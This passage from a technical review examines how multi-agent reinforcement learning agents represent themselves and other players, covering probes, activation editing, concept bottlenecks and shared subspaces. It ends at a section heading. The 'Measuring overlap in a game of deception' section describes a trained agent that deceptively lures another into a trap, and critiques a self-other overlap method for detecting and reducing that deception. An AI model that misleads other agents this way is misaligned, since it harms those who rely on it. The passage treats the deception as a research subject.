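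Baker and colleagues used transfer tests to find out what the agents had learned. They replaced the final layers of agents trained on hide-and-seek, then trained the agents on five new tasks. They compared these agents with a group that started from random weights and another that had first been rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations.

| Task | What the agent does | Result for agents trained on hide-and-seek |
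|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Reports how many of six boxes went left after they disappear | Slightly worse than the exploration-trained agents |
| Lock and return | Finds and locks a box, then goes back to where it started | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Sequential lock | Locks four boxes in an order it has to discover | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Construction from blueprint | Places boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both other groups |
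| Shelter construction | Builds a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as from random weights, but slower to learn |

The differences were small, and the shelter result is surprising because these agents had spent hundreds of millions of games around shelters. Baker and colleagues conjecture that the results were mixed because the agents' skill representations are "entangled and difficult to fine-tune", meaning that the skills are tied to the original game and hard to reuse elsewhere. This is a proposed explanation of the learning curves, not a measurement of the hidden state, and it is not evidence about whether the codes for different players are mixed together.

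The tests couldn't have detected whether an agent mixed its codes for itself and its teammates, because each test had only one agent. The researchers filled the inputs for other hiders with zeros to fit the new tasks to the old network.

Object counting is the only test that uses a frozen hidden state, and it uses it to predict the number of boxes. The classifier passes the LSTM's activity through an extra layer of 64 units before choosing among the seven possible answers, so it isn't a linear probe. If each box is equally likely to go left or right, always answering "three" would be right 31% of the time, which is the baseline for the classifier's accuracy.

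An appendix reports the same tests on agents saved at each of the six stages of strategy. In lock and return, which depends on remembering a location, the agents improved at every stage, and those from the last stage did 20% better than those from the first. In object counting, however, agents from the first stage, when hiders only ran and seekers only chased, did far better than agents from any later stage. Information in the hidden state can therefore fade as play becomes more sophisticated. Information about self-visibility might fade in the same way, since it matters most to a hider that is being chased in the open and least to one behind a locked wall of boxes.

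*AgentGarten* (2026) also uses hide-and-seek, but its hiders and seekers are built on foundation models, which are large networks already trained on material from the web. They play from first-person images and never receive object coordinates or the opponent's observations. Because the models had much general knowledge before their first game, finding separate codes for self and other in them wouldn't show that hide-and-seek had produced the separation.

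The original game is still the better place to test this. OpenAI released the code for its environments, so a researcher could train new agents and stop at the running and chasing stage, long before the 132 million games that the default agents needed to learn to defend against ramps. The researcher would have to probe the network that chooses actions. OpenAI also trained a second network to estimate future reward, but it receives the full state of the game, so finding a player's position in it would reveal very little about what the agent knows.

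A game with two or more hiders, unlike the Columbia game, would also allow the companion test for team facts, which checks whether an agent's hidden state identifies which of two teammates a seeker can see. The agent's own view of the seeker would need to be similar in both cases, so a researcher could use only frames in which the seeker is in front of the agent, at a similar distance, and facing either the agent or its teammate.

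## Whether agents track and use other players' goals

Good team play depends on what other players are about to do, as well as on who holds a flag or who is in view. The game doesn't show an opponent's next target, so an agent has to infer it from positions and movements. Whether agents do this matters for how they separate themselves from others, because an agent that represented a lot about itself and almost nothing about other players would have little to keep separate. Researchers usually define a goal by its outcome, such as where a player ends up, so decoding a goal doesn't imply that the agent attributes a mental state to anyone.

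### Three agents and three landmarks

*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) uses a game in which three agents move around a flat world with three landmarks. The reward rises as the nearest agent to each landmark gets closer, and it drops with every collision, so the agents do best by spreading out. Each agent observes 14 numbers: its own velocity and position, and the positions of the landmarks and the other two agents relative to itself. It doesn't receive the others' velocities and has no memory, so it can't tell which way they are moving.

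After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers froze the agents and recorded 4,000 more episodes of 25 steps each. They fitted linear probes to predict, at every step, the landmark where each agent would finish. In the extended journal version, *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), probes of the first hidden layer predicted the other agents' final landmarks with 55% to 80% accuracy, compared with 50% to 70% in the 2018 version and 33% for guessing. Accuracy generally rose over the episode. Probes generally predicted an agent's own final landmark better than the others'. Probes of the second hidden layer were less accurate than those of the first, and probes of the raw observation and of the agent's actions were close to chance.

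The advantage for an agent's own landmark is real, but it needn't come from any special treatment of the self. The hidden layers determine where the agent goes, so they have to contain its destination in some form. The other agents' destinations are also harder to compute. If $l_i$ is the position of landmark $i$ relative to the agent and $p_j$ is the relative position of agent $j$, the two squared distances to the landmark are

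$$d_{\text{self},i}^2 = \lVert l_i \rVert^2, \qquad d_{j,i}^2 = \lVert l_i \rVert^2 - 2\, l_i \cdot p_j + \lVert p_j \rVert^2.$$

To find the landmark nearest to agent $j$, an agent must multiply landmark coordinates by $j$'s coordinates, which it doesn't need to do to find the landmark nearest to itself. A linear probe on the raw observation can't do either calculation, which helps explain why it did so badly.

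The 33% baseline is also too low because, as with flag-holding, one agent's destination usually rules out the same destination for the others. If the agents always spread out, a probe that read only the agent's own destination could predict a partner's destination correctly half the time. They didn't always spread out, so the fair baseline is between 33% and 50%. An accuracy of 80% is well above that range, but 55% is close to the top of it. A stricter test would use only episodes in which the agent finished at landmark 1 and its partners covered the other two, and measure how often the probe correctly predicts which of those two a given partner reached.

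Matiisen and colleagues compared the hidden layers with the network's input and output but did not report results for an untrained network. A layer with random weights also transforms the 14 input numbers non-linearly, so a linear probe might find the nearest landmark more easily from 128 such units than from the raw coordinates. The results therefore show that partners' destinations can be read from the first layer, but they do not show how much of this is due to training.

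The probes didn't reach 100% accuracy even in the last steps, when the other agents had nearly arrived. The researchers suggest that an agent only needs to represent whether its own landmark will be free, not which partner is going where. If so, much of what the agent represents about the other players is information it needs for its own plan.

### Partners that never change their minds

The same project tested whether agents adjust to where their partners go. The researchers paired each trained agent with two scripted partners, called "Sheldon" agents, each of which always went straight to its own fixed landmark. The trained agent only had to go to the remaining landmark.

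Agents trained in the ordinary way mostly failed at this unless the free landmark was one they already favoured. The table gives results from one training run. The middle column covers only the 48% of episodes in which the three trained agents succeeded together.

| Agent | How often it covered landmarks 1, 2 and 3 with its usual partners | Success when landmark 1, 2 or 3 was the only free one |
|---|---|---|
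| 1 | 74%, 25%, 1% | 65%, 42%, 3% |
| 2 | 25%, 75%, 0% | 28%, 75%, 2% |
| 3 | 1%, 0%, 99% | 5%, 2%, 78% |

Agent 3 had effectively learned to go to landmark 3 almost always. This works with familiar partners that have learned complementary habits, and agent 3 can do it without knowing where they are heading. It also makes probing for agent 3's destination useless, because a probe that always predicts landmark 3 is almost perfectly accurate.

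For this reason, the probe scores come from different agents, which the researchers trained while shuffling the order of the agents in every episode to discourage fixed habits. Partner goals were decodable from these shuffled agents, whereas the ordinary agents failed badly with Sheldon agents. Averaged over five training runs, the ordinary agents' success rate fell from 55% with their usual partners to 31% with Sheldon agents, while the shuffled agents' rate fell only from 43% to 40%.

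That stability is weak evidence that the shuffled agents used their partners' goals, because 40% is a poor score here. The scripted partners always do their part, so an agent that picked a landmark at random and always reached it would succeed a third of the time. The ordinary agents in the table succeeded in 65% to 78% of episodes when their favourite landmark was the free one, and an agent that could find any free landmark should do about as well whichever one was free. The shuffled agents' average number of collisions also rose about tenfold with Sheldon agents, which would happen if they kept pushing towards occupied landmarks. They probably made some use of their partners' positions, but far less than an accuracy of up to 80% might suggest.

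### Forecasts from the memory of OpenAI Five

In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) looked for goals in a much larger system. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. An LSTM controlled each character, and the system trained by playing against current and past versions of itself.

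The researchers trained decoders to predict future events from the LSTM's hidden state. "Team objectives" included the player destroying a tower, and "enemy objectives" meant the opponents destroying one of the team's buildings. If $x_t$ is 1 when the event happens at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, the decoder's target is

$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\; x_t), \qquad \gamma = 1 - \tfrac{1}{900}.$$

The target is 1 when the event occurs and gets smaller the further in the future the event is. At about 7.5 steps a second, an event one minute away gives a target of about 0.6. Training slices lasted only 34 seconds, so when a slice ended before the event, training used the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice in place of the unknown outcome.

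Hidden states from around model version 10,000 gave the best predictions of team objectives on 1,000 self-play games. Predictions of enemy objectives kept improving until training ended at version 56,000. This might mean the network first learned to represent its own side's plans and then took much longer to learn to anticipate the other side's.

However, the two predictions concern different facts about the two players. A character's hidden state helps determine whether that character attacks a tower, but it doesn't control what the five opponents do. The opponents also changed during training and may have become easier to predict because they played more consistently. If the hidden state encodes that a building is badly damaged and undefended, a decoder can predict that the building will be lost without any information about the opponents' goals.

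The decoders are also multi-layer networks, so like the complex probes mentioned earlier, they may compute a fact that the agent hasn't. Suppose one hidden unit encodes whether the opponents are on the left or right of the map, another encodes the same for the defenders, and the opponents attack whenever the defenders are on the other side. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, but a multi-layer decoder can classify all four, so it could predict the attack even if OpenAI Five had never combined the two facts.

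This problem affects the comparison between versions less. If all the decoders had the same design, their own computing power can't explain why later hidden states gave better predictions, so something in the hidden states or the games must have changed.

Raiman and colleagues also ran the decoders on OpenAI Five's April 2019 matches against the world champions, OG. In the second game, the decoders predicted that OpenAI Five would attack a tower on the left of the enemy base. When an enemy character came to defend the tower, the decoders stopped predicting that the attack would continue. The hidden state thus contained a forecast of the team's own actions, and this forecast changed in response to an opponent. The researchers did not report editing the hidden state, so it is unknown whether changing the forecast would have changed the attack.

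### Partners' abilities and opponents' identities

More recent studies have decoded lasting traits of other players. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, an agent and a partner make soup in the cooking game Overcooked. Partners differ in how fast they prepare ingredients and how fast they serve. The agent has an extra action that assigns the partner to one of these jobs.

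Probes predicted a partner's speeds best from agents that had trained with many partners and could assign their jobs. They did worse on agents that had trained with only one partner, and worst on agents that had trained with many partners but couldn't direct them. The middle result counts against the idea that the probes detect a learned model of partners. An agent that had trained with only one partner had no reason to learn how partners differ, but probes could still predict their speeds from its hidden state. Fast partners produce different observations from slow ones, and a recurrent network retains some trace of those observations. The study's baseline, a probe fitted to random numbers, can't measure this effect, but a probe fitted to an untrained recurrent network could.

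The behavioural evidence is stronger. Halfway through some episodes, the researchers replaced a partner that was fast at preparing ingredients with one that was fast at serving. The agent had mostly assigned the first partner to ingredients, but it mostly assigned the new one to serving. Soup production also recovered. So the agent was responding to something about its partner's performance, although this doesn't show that it relied on the activity the probes read.

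*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) compared a trained encoder with an untrained one. The agent has several recurrent encoders, which are trained to predict such things as the opponents' actions and the agent's own future reward. In all three games tested, a linear classifier identified the opponent better from the reward-predicting encoder alone than from an untrained encoder. In a simplified form of poker, the classifier's accuracy with the untrained encoder was close to chance, so nearly all of the information about which opponent the agent faced came from training.

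This result shows that information about the self and information about others can be hard to separate. The encoder was trained to predict the agent's own future reward, which required information about the opponent. Agents with the full set of encoders mostly matched or outscored agents without any opponent model. However, the agents without one also had no memory, so some of the difference in scores may have come from memory rather than from knowing the opponent.

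Other designers build the separation into the agent. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) gives an agent one state for choosing actions and another for estimating its partner's state. When the partner goes out of view, the training targets include places it could have reached since the agent last saw it. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network to output a probability for each intention on a fixed list, such as picking up an onion. Decoding a partner's goal from either system would be unsurprising, since the designers supplied the correct answers during training.

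### A decoded goal that didn't redirect the agent

Calvin Cao tried to change an agent's representation of its partner's goal, not just read it, in *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, published on a personal website in 2026. In this small grid experiment, described earlier, each agent receives its own goal but not its partner's. The two agents start at the bottom of the grid, have to reach goals at the ends of three corridors, and are penalized if they collide in a bottleneck. They use a modified version of the network that Bush and colleagues studied in Sokoban. Its memory holds 32 numbers for each of the grid's 63 squares, or 2,016 in all.

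After showing that a linear probe could decode the partner's corridor from this memory, Cao scaled the probe's weight vector for one corridor to the same length as the memory state and added it to that state during an episode. If the agent relied on this direction, adding it should have made the agent act as though its partner were heading for that corridor.

The edit slightly changed the probabilities of the agent's next actions, but its longer-term behaviour stayed the same. Of the three corridor directions, only the one for the right-hand corridor had a larger immediate effect than a random vector, by a factor of 1.35. Even this may be luck, because if Cao used a single random vector and all four vectors were equally likely to have the largest effect, at least one corridor direction would have a larger effect than the random one three times in four.

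### Why the agent may not have responded

Cao suggests that the direction that best predicts the partner's corridor differs from the directions that the policy reads. A two-unit example shows how this can happen even when the policy does use the fact. Let $f$ be 1 if the partner is heading left and 0 otherwise, and let $n$ be unrelated activity that affects both units:

$$h_1 = f + n, \qquad h_2 = n.$$

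The best linear probe has weights (1, −1). It computes $h_1 - h_2$, which removes the unrelated activity $n$ and leaves $f$. Suppose the policy reads $h_1 + h_2 = f + 2n$, which also depends on the partner's direction. Adding the probe's weights to the hidden state raises one unit and lowers the other by the same amount, so the sum and the behaviour stay the same. Adding (1, 0), the average change in the hidden state when the partner heads left, raises the sum by 1. The weights that best read a fact from the hidden state can therefore be the wrong vector to add when editing that fact.

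The game also gave the agent little reason to respond to the edit. The agent's own assigned goal determined which corridor it had to take, and the edit didn't change that goal. Even with false information about its partner, the agent should therefore take the same route, perhaps pausing first to avoid a collision. The unchanged route doesn't show whether the agent ignores its partner's goal or uses it only to time its entry into a bottleneck.

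New observations may also have erased the edit, as they could in Capture the Flag, because the grid still showed where the partner was really going. Cao's account doesn't describe a check for this. Bush and colleagues decoded their Sokoban agent's plan four steps into edited episodes and compared it with the plan in unedited ones, which showed whether the edit had changed the plan.

The probe may also have inferred the partner's goal from a representation of its position, since the partner's movements could already have revealed its corridor. In that case, the policy may have used only the position. Finally, the two agents shared the same weights, which Cao regards as a serious confound for any claim about how one agent models another.

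Cao also tried Overcooked, using agents that other researchers had trained. The agents' memory was a flat list of 64 numbers, with no separate part for each square. Adding the direction for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points, but Cao couldn't tell whether the agent now represented a dish in a particular place, a dish in its partner's hands or nothing sensible. A large effect on the score is no more informative than a small one unless the researcher has predicted how the behaviour should change.

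### Building a better test

A better test would start with a task in which the agent's best action depends on its partner's goal. For example, the agent could earn the same reward in either of two corridors, provided that its partner takes the other one. An agent whose hidden state encodes that its partner is going left should then go right.

The partner should reveal its goal early and then disappear behind a wall, while the agent waits in a fixed position. The researcher would run the episode twice from the same start, with the partner heading left in one run and right in the other. After the partner disappears, the agent's observations are identical in both runs, and only its memory differs. Swapping the hidden states between the runs at that moment should also swap which corridor the agent chooses. Both states occur in normal play, and nothing on the grid contradicts the new memory.

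If the exchange works, the researcher can copy smaller parts of the difference between the hidden states to find which ones encode the goal. The average difference between "left" and "right" runs would be a better starting point than the probe's weights. As a control, the researcher could exchange hidden states between two runs where the partner went the same way, which should change nothing.

Running the same procedure on the agent's own goal would test whether the agent distinguishes that goal from its partner's. The researcher would briefly show the agent its assigned corridor, remove this information from the input, and swap the agent's memories between two runs with different assignments. If the agent makes the distinction, it should move towards a corridor that the edit marks as its own goal and away from one marked as its partner's.

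*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* proposes a related experiment as future work, in which an agent starts an episode with its hidden state from the end of an earlier one. If that state contains useful information about a partner, the agent should adapt faster when it meets the same partner again.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows that patching one part of a network at a time can miss effects that depend on two parts together. In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, a predicted interaction was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when the researchers patched both parts at once. An agent's representation of its partner's goal could easily depend on such a combination, for example if one part of the memory encoded the partner and another encoded the corridor. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in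 LLM Agents* (2026) points out that in games between agents, one altered action changes everything the players respond to afterwards, so it removes a direction from the language model's activity and lets the game continue instead of measuring only the next output.

Researchers can already make continuous edits of this kind to the controllers of robot teams. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on a frozen policy and uses a second policy to edit a few of the autoencoder's features as the robots move. The edits target the robots' own speed, formation and avoidance of cameras. A similar method might work on features that encode a partner's goal, if researchers could find them.

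### Overwriting what an agent estimates about its teammate

Another approach avoids the search for the right direction by designing the network so that each fact has a known place. Grupen and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, introduced concept bottleneck policies for this purpose. One part of the network turns the observation into estimates of named facts, or concepts, such as the agent's own position, its teammate's orientation and whether its teammate has soup. The rest of the network chooses an action from these estimates alone:

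$$\pi(a \mid o) = \pi^{\text{act}}(a \mid \hat{c}), \qquad \hat{c} = f(o).$$

Training combines the usual reward objective with a penalty for estimates that differ from the correct values in the game. To test whether an agent uses its estimate of a fact, the researcher overwrites the estimate with another value and measures how much reward the team loses.

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), Grupen's doctoral thesis, reports the experiments in detail. In a cooking game with ingredients and tools on both sides of the kitchen, some pairs learned to divide the work and others learned to cook separately. Overwriting all the agents' estimates about their teammates made the reward of a cooperating pair collapse but didn't lower the reward of a pair that worked separately. The agents in the second pair still had these estimates, because training required them, but didn't need them.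 This is direct evidence that an agent can represent facts about another player without using them.

Overwriting one estimate at a time showed that the cooperating pair depended almost entirely on the teammate's orientation. The effect remained when the replacement orientations came from ordinary play, so unnatural inputs were not the cause. Agents trained without orientation as a concept depended instead on whether the teammate had soup. The thesis concludes that the agents coordinate through narrow conventions, much like the landmark agents' favourite spots, that a new partner could easily break.

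Concept leakage is another possible explanation for the reliance on a single estimate. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites research on this effect, in which a network passes extra information through the bottleneck by encoding it in the concept estimates. For instance, small variations in the estimate of the teammate's orientation might also encode whether a pot is ready. Overwriting the estimate would then remove both facts, and the loss of reward would appear to come from orientation alone.

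The thesis also includes experiments that overwrite agents' estimates about themselves. This sharply reduces the team's reward when both agents contribute, but makes no difference when the overwritten agent stands still throughout the episode. The method can therefore compare how much a team depends on an agent's information about itself and about its teammate, which is close to what is needed to test whether agents use the two kinds of information differently.

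In a version of Capture the Flag from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games, these interventions suggested that two red teammates had taken on different roles. One lost reward when the researchers overwrote its estimates of itself, its home flag and the blue attacker, which fits a defender. The other depended on its estimates of both flags and all the other players, which fits an attacker that travels between the bases. Watching the agents play supported this reading. An agent's role in the team can therefore affect which facts about others it uses, even when every agent has the same list of concepts.

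A drop in reward after an intervention can suggest the wrong relationship between agents. In Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, interventions affected the rewards of agents 1 and 2 together, as if they were coordinating. Further analysis suggested that agent 1 was instead relying on agent 4, whose orientation helped it decide when to move in and eat the apples that appeared after cleaning. Overwriting agent 1's estimate of that orientation disrupted its route and made it collide with agent 2.

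Concept bottlenecks show that agents can use information about themselves and others differently, but they can't show that this separation arises from reward, because the designers defined a separate slot for facts about each player and trained the network to fill it correctly. The concepts are also mostly physical facts, such as positions and orientations, rather than goals.

*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lets an expert define the concepts and correct an agent's mistaken estimates while it runs. Sun and colleagues let the network learn its own concepts, so finding a split between self and other among them would be more interesting than finding one among concepts an expert had defined. But their method also combines all the agents' concepts into a shared context that influences each agent's choices. An agent can therefore get information about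 its teammates from their networks, without inferring anything from their behavior.

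## Separate codes, shared codes and activity that matches between agents

Concept bottlenecks give each player separate slots in a network. The agent of Raileanu and colleagues, described earlier, uses Self Other-Modeling, which instead has one set of weights for both players.

### One policy run from two positions

The agent's network $f$ receives a map that marks the acting player's location, that player's goal and the other player's goal. The agent never sees the other player's real goal, so it uses an estimate, $\tilde z$. It runs the network twice with the same weights $\theta$:

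$$\pi_{\text{act}} = f_\theta(s_{\text{self}},\, z_{\text{self}},\, \tilde z), \qquad \pi_{\text{infer}} = f_\theta(s_{\text{other}},\, \tilde z,\, z_{\text{self}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{act}}$ gives the probabilities of the agent's own next actions, and $\pi_{\text{infer}}$ gives the probabilities of what it would do if it stood where the other player stands and had the goal $\tilde z$. Once the other player has taken an action $a$, the agent adjusts its estimate to make that action more likely:

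$$\tilde z \leftarrow \tilde z + \eta\, \nabla_{\tilde z} \log \pi_{\text{infer}}(a).$$

If the other player walks towards a red coin, the agent's estimate of that player's goal moves towards "red", because the agent itself would walk that way if it wanted red coins. The agent usually adjusts the estimate ten times per step of the game, while its weights stay fixed until the episode ends. This description leaves out an operation that keeps the estimate close to a single goal.

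Raileanu and colleagues tested the method in three grid games. They compared it with agents that didn't infer goals, some of which learned to predict the other player's actions instead.

| Game | How the two goals interact | Result for agents that inferred goals |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | Both players gain from coins in either player's colour and lose from coins in a third | Collected more coins in the partner's colour than in the third colour; the comparison agents collected both equally |
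| Recipe | The players need some of the same scarce items, and only one can finish | Won about 75–80% of games against the comparison agents |
| Door | One player has to stand on a switch that opens the other's door | Succeeded somewhat more often on average |

The agents correctly estimated the other player's goal and kept that estimate to the end in roughly 60% to 80% of episodes. In the coin and recipe games, they reached 80% of these correct estimates within the first five steps.

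The same network chooses the agent's actions and infers the other player's goal, so the two kinds of run share a code by construction. A unit that responds when the acting player wants red coins will represent the agent's goal in the first kind of run and the other player's goal in the second. A probe for the acting player's goal should therefore transfer between the two, at least in similar situations.

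In the run that chooses an action, however, the two goals arrive through different inputs, so the network can keep them apart or merge them. The games differ in how much they reward keeping them apart. The coin game's reward formula treats both players' colours alike, so a network could do well by merging them into "colours that one of us wants". In the recipe game, an agent that confused its own recipe with its opponent's would collect the wrong items. Raileanu and colleagues measured only behaviour and the accuracy of the estimates, so we can't tell from those results what the hidden layers did with the two goals.

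The method also gives the simulated player the agent's own true goal, $z_{\text{self}}$, which the real player can't see. In the coin game, the simulated partner would collect coins of the agent's colour from the start, while the real one might walk past them because it hasn't yet worked out that they are useful. The agent could then draw the wrong conclusion about its partner's goal.

The agent also has to assume that the other player would act as it would. In the door game, an agent that had only stood on switches would have no useful policy for walking to a door, so it couldn't recognise where its partner was heading, but the agents in the experiment learned both roles. Raileanu and colleagues list players who differ from the agent as a problem for future work.

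### Networks that track two positions

An agent could also keep track of both players in a single run. In *Not so griddy*, Redman, Acosta and colleagues (2024) studied recurrent networks that follow two moving agents at once. They trained the networks without reinforcement learning, by giving them the correct output at every step, and the networks never chose an action.

The task was path integration, or working out a position from a starting point and a series of directions and speeds. Each network had 4,096 recurrent units and 512 outputs modelled on place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is in a particular spot. Earlier networks trained to track one agent had developed units that resemble three kinds of brain cell. Grid cells are active at points that form a triangular lattice, border cells are active near walls, and band cells are active in parallel stripes.

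For two agents at positions $z_1$ and $z_2$, the correct activity of output $i$ was the sum of its responses to each of them:

$$p_i = D(z_1, c_i) + D(z_2, c_i),$$

where $c_i$ is the output's preferred spot and $D$ depends on an agent's distance from it. The networks had an error below 10 centimetres on nearly half of 5,000 test paths in an arena 2.2 metres wide. Networks trained on one agent did badly when tested on two, with an error of about a metre. But networks trained on two agents could track one with an error below 10 centimetres.

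The networks that tracked two agents had weaker grid cells and stronger border and band cells than those that tracked one. Some units responded to the relative position of the two agents, and many of these were most active when the agents were close together. Removing the units that carried the most information about relative position harmed tracking more than removing the strongest grid, border or band units. Networks of half the size trained on a single agent didn't develop the same pattern of cell types, so the change wasn't simply due to having less capacity per agent.

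The code for the two agents was largely shared. Redman and colleagues mapped each unit's activity against one agent's position and then against the other's, and the maps were nearly identical. They point out that nothing in the training objective distinguishes the agents. Their decoder didn't label the agents either. It sorted the most active outputs into two clusters and matched the clusters to the agents in whichever order gave the smaller error.

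This symmetry can lose information about which agent is which. In the published method, the network's starting state comes from the same summed outputs, so it contains two starting positions but doesn't link either to a particular stream of movements. Suppose the agents start 50 and 150 centimetres along a line, and one moves 20 centimetres to the right while the other stands still. They could end at 70 and 150 or at 50 and 170, and the network can't distinguish these outcomes unless the agents' turns at the walls provide evidence. This may explain some of the larger errors. Johnston and colleagues described the same difficulty for monkeys choosing between two offers.

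Relative position doesn't separate self from other either. A unit that is active when two agents are close stays active if they swap places, because it represents a fact about the pair. These networks are therefore weak evidence about Capture the Flag agents, whose observations and rewards both single out one player. But they show that tracking a second player can change how a network represents space, rather than just adding a second copy of the same map.

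### Measuring overlap in a game of deception

Some researchers want to reduce the separation between self and other. *Self-Other Overlap*, a 2024 forum post about research at the company AE Studio, proposed training AI models to have similar internal activity when they reason about themselves and about others. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) applied this training mainly to language models, but also tested it on reinforcement learning agents in a small game.

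In an experiment by Carauleanu and colleagues, a blue agent and a red agent move around a flat world with two landmarks, a goal and a trap for red. Both agents earn reward for approaching the goal, but only blue can tell which landmark is the goal, so red learns to follow blue. Carauleanu and colleagues trained an honest blue agent, which was rewarded only for getting close to the goal, and a deceptive one, which also earned reward when red was near the trap. The honest agent goes straight to the goal, but the deceptive agent heads for the trap first when red is following.

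Blue's network has two hidden layers of 64 units. It receives red's relative position only if red is within a certain distance, and zeros otherwise. The researchers take a moment when red is out of range and record the 128 hidden activations, which they call "self". They then edit the observation to place red within range, run the network again and call the result "other". The overlap is the negative mean squared error between the two:

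$$\text{overlap} = -\frac{1}{128}\sum_{i=1}^{128}\left(a_i^{\text{self}} - a_i^{\text{other}}\right)^2.$$

Overlap reaches its maximum, zero, when the activations are identical. The honest agent had a higher average overlap than the deceptive one. Classifying the agents by this average was correct 94% of the time with 100 to 500 episodes per random seed, and 100% of the time with 500 to 1,000 episodes.

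These percentages are limited evidence about deception in general. The researchers describe training one honest and one deceptive baseline, so the seeds seem to have varied the episodes but not the networks. Even two networks trained with the same reward will differ slightly in average overlap, and enough episodes will make that difference detectable. To show that overlap identifies deception, researchers would need many independently trained agents of each kind.

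Carauleanu and colleagues also trained the deceptive agent for another 10,000 episodes while penalising low overlap. The agent still earned reward for trapping red, and a second penalty discouraged it from moving differently from the original deceptive agent. The researchers counted movements towards the trap when red was in range and the goal lay in a sufficiently different direction, repeating the count for many definitions of "towards" and "different". Across eight random seeds, the retrained agent made fewer such movements than the original under most definitions, and behaved more like the honest agent.

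### Overlap or blindness

The "self" activations come from a moment when red is out of view, and the "other" activations come from the same moment with red added. Blue's own position is in both. The measure may therefore record how strongly the network responds to red's presence rather than how differently it represents itself and red.

The first layer makes this clear. Let $r$ be red's relative position, $V$ the weights that connect it to the first hidden layer, and $x$ the rest of the observation with its own weights $W$. Before the activation function, the layer computes

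$$Wx + b \quad \text{without red}, \qquad Wx + Vr + b \quad \text{with red}.$$

The difference is $Vr$, which the activation function (a leaky ReLU) can shrink but never enlarge. Training can therefore raise overlap to its maximum by reducing $V$ to zero, which makes the agent blind to red. The agent then can't adapt its route to a follower, so it might well stop luring red into the trap even though it doesn't represent red as more like itself.

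Blindness to red would also explain why the honest agent had more overlap. Its reward depended only on its own distance from the goal, so it had little reason to respond to red. The deceptive agent had to respond to red to earn its extra reward.

The measure depends on the length of one vector, the change in the hidden state when another player is added, whereas whether a network has separate codes depends on the angle between two vectors, one for the agent and one for the other player. The measure can therefore give a higher overlap for a network with separate codes than for one with a shared code. In the earlier two-unit example, network A has entirely separate codes for flag-holding, and network B has a largely shared one. When the teammate picks up the flag, A's state goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), which gives an overlap of −0.5, and B's state goes from (0, 0) to (2, 0), which gives −2.

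The score also depends on the scale of the activations. If the activations in a network's last hidden layer were halved and the weights applied to them were doubled, the network would behave exactly the same, but that layer's mean squared error would fall to a quarter.

The second penalty in the retraining experiment partly answers the objection. Carauleanu and colleagues included it to preserve useful distinctions between self and other, and it should discourage complete blindness to red wherever the original agent's movements depended on it. But the retrained agent stopped making many of those movements, so the penalty didn't preserve the responses that matter here. There appears to be no published reply to the objection and no independent replication of the game experiment.

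The researchers could test for blindness by giving blue a harmless reason to respond to red, such as a penalty for collisions. If the retrained agent stopped luring red but still avoided it, blindness couldn't explain the change. A better measure of overlap would compare the same fact about both players. For example, the researchers could train one network to play both roles, then compare how its hidden state changes when it reaches the trap with how it changes when the other player does.

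### When two networks' activity matches

Other studies record two networks at the same time and look for activity that rises and falls together. The part of one network's activity that varies in step with the other's is called a *shared subspace*. This is different from a shared code, which lies within one network.

Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, calculated shared subspaces for pairs of mice and pairs of artificial agents. They first rescale every neuron or unit to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If $X$ and $Y$ contain the two networks' activity, with a row for each unit and a column for each of $T$ moments, the matrix

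$$C = \tfrac{1}{T}\, X Y^{\top} = W_X\, \Delta\, W_Y^{\top}$$

contains the correlation of every unit in one network with every unit in the other. The right-hand side is its singular value decomposition. The first columns of $W_X$ and $W_Y$ are the pair of directions, one in each network, along which activity varies together most strongly. Each later pair captures the strongest relationship that remains, at right angles to the earlier ones.

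Some pairs will match by chance, so the researchers shift one recording in time relative to the other, 10,000 times, and keep only directions that match better than 97.5% of the shifted versions. These directions form the *shared subspace*. Everything at right angles to them is the *unique subspace*.

Two teammates, P and Q, can have perfectly matching activity even if each completely separates self from other. Suppose both run network A, whose first unit means "I hold the flag" and second unit means "my teammate holds it".

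| Who holds the flag | Share of the time | P's state | Q's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 25% | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Q | 25% | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Nobody | 50% | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

P's first unit always equals Q's second, and P's second always equals Q's first. The correlation matrix is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} -\tfrac{1}{3} & 1 \\ 1 & -\tfrac{1}{3} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The strongest pair of directions is (1, −1) in P and (−1, 1) in Q, which are also the directions that best distinguish self from other. The first measures "me rather than my teammate" and the second measures "my teammate rather than me". Both measure the same fact about the game, so they match exactly. The other pair, (1, 1) in both networks, measures "one of us has it" and also matches exactly. The shared subspace therefore contains all of both agents' activity and the unique subspace is empty, even though each agent's codes for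 itself and its teammate are at right angles.

An agent can also use a shared code for itself and its teammate without having a shared subspace with another agent. Two copies of network B in unrelated matches have no shared subspace, but each copy still uses largely the same code for itself and its teammate.

### Chasers and explorers

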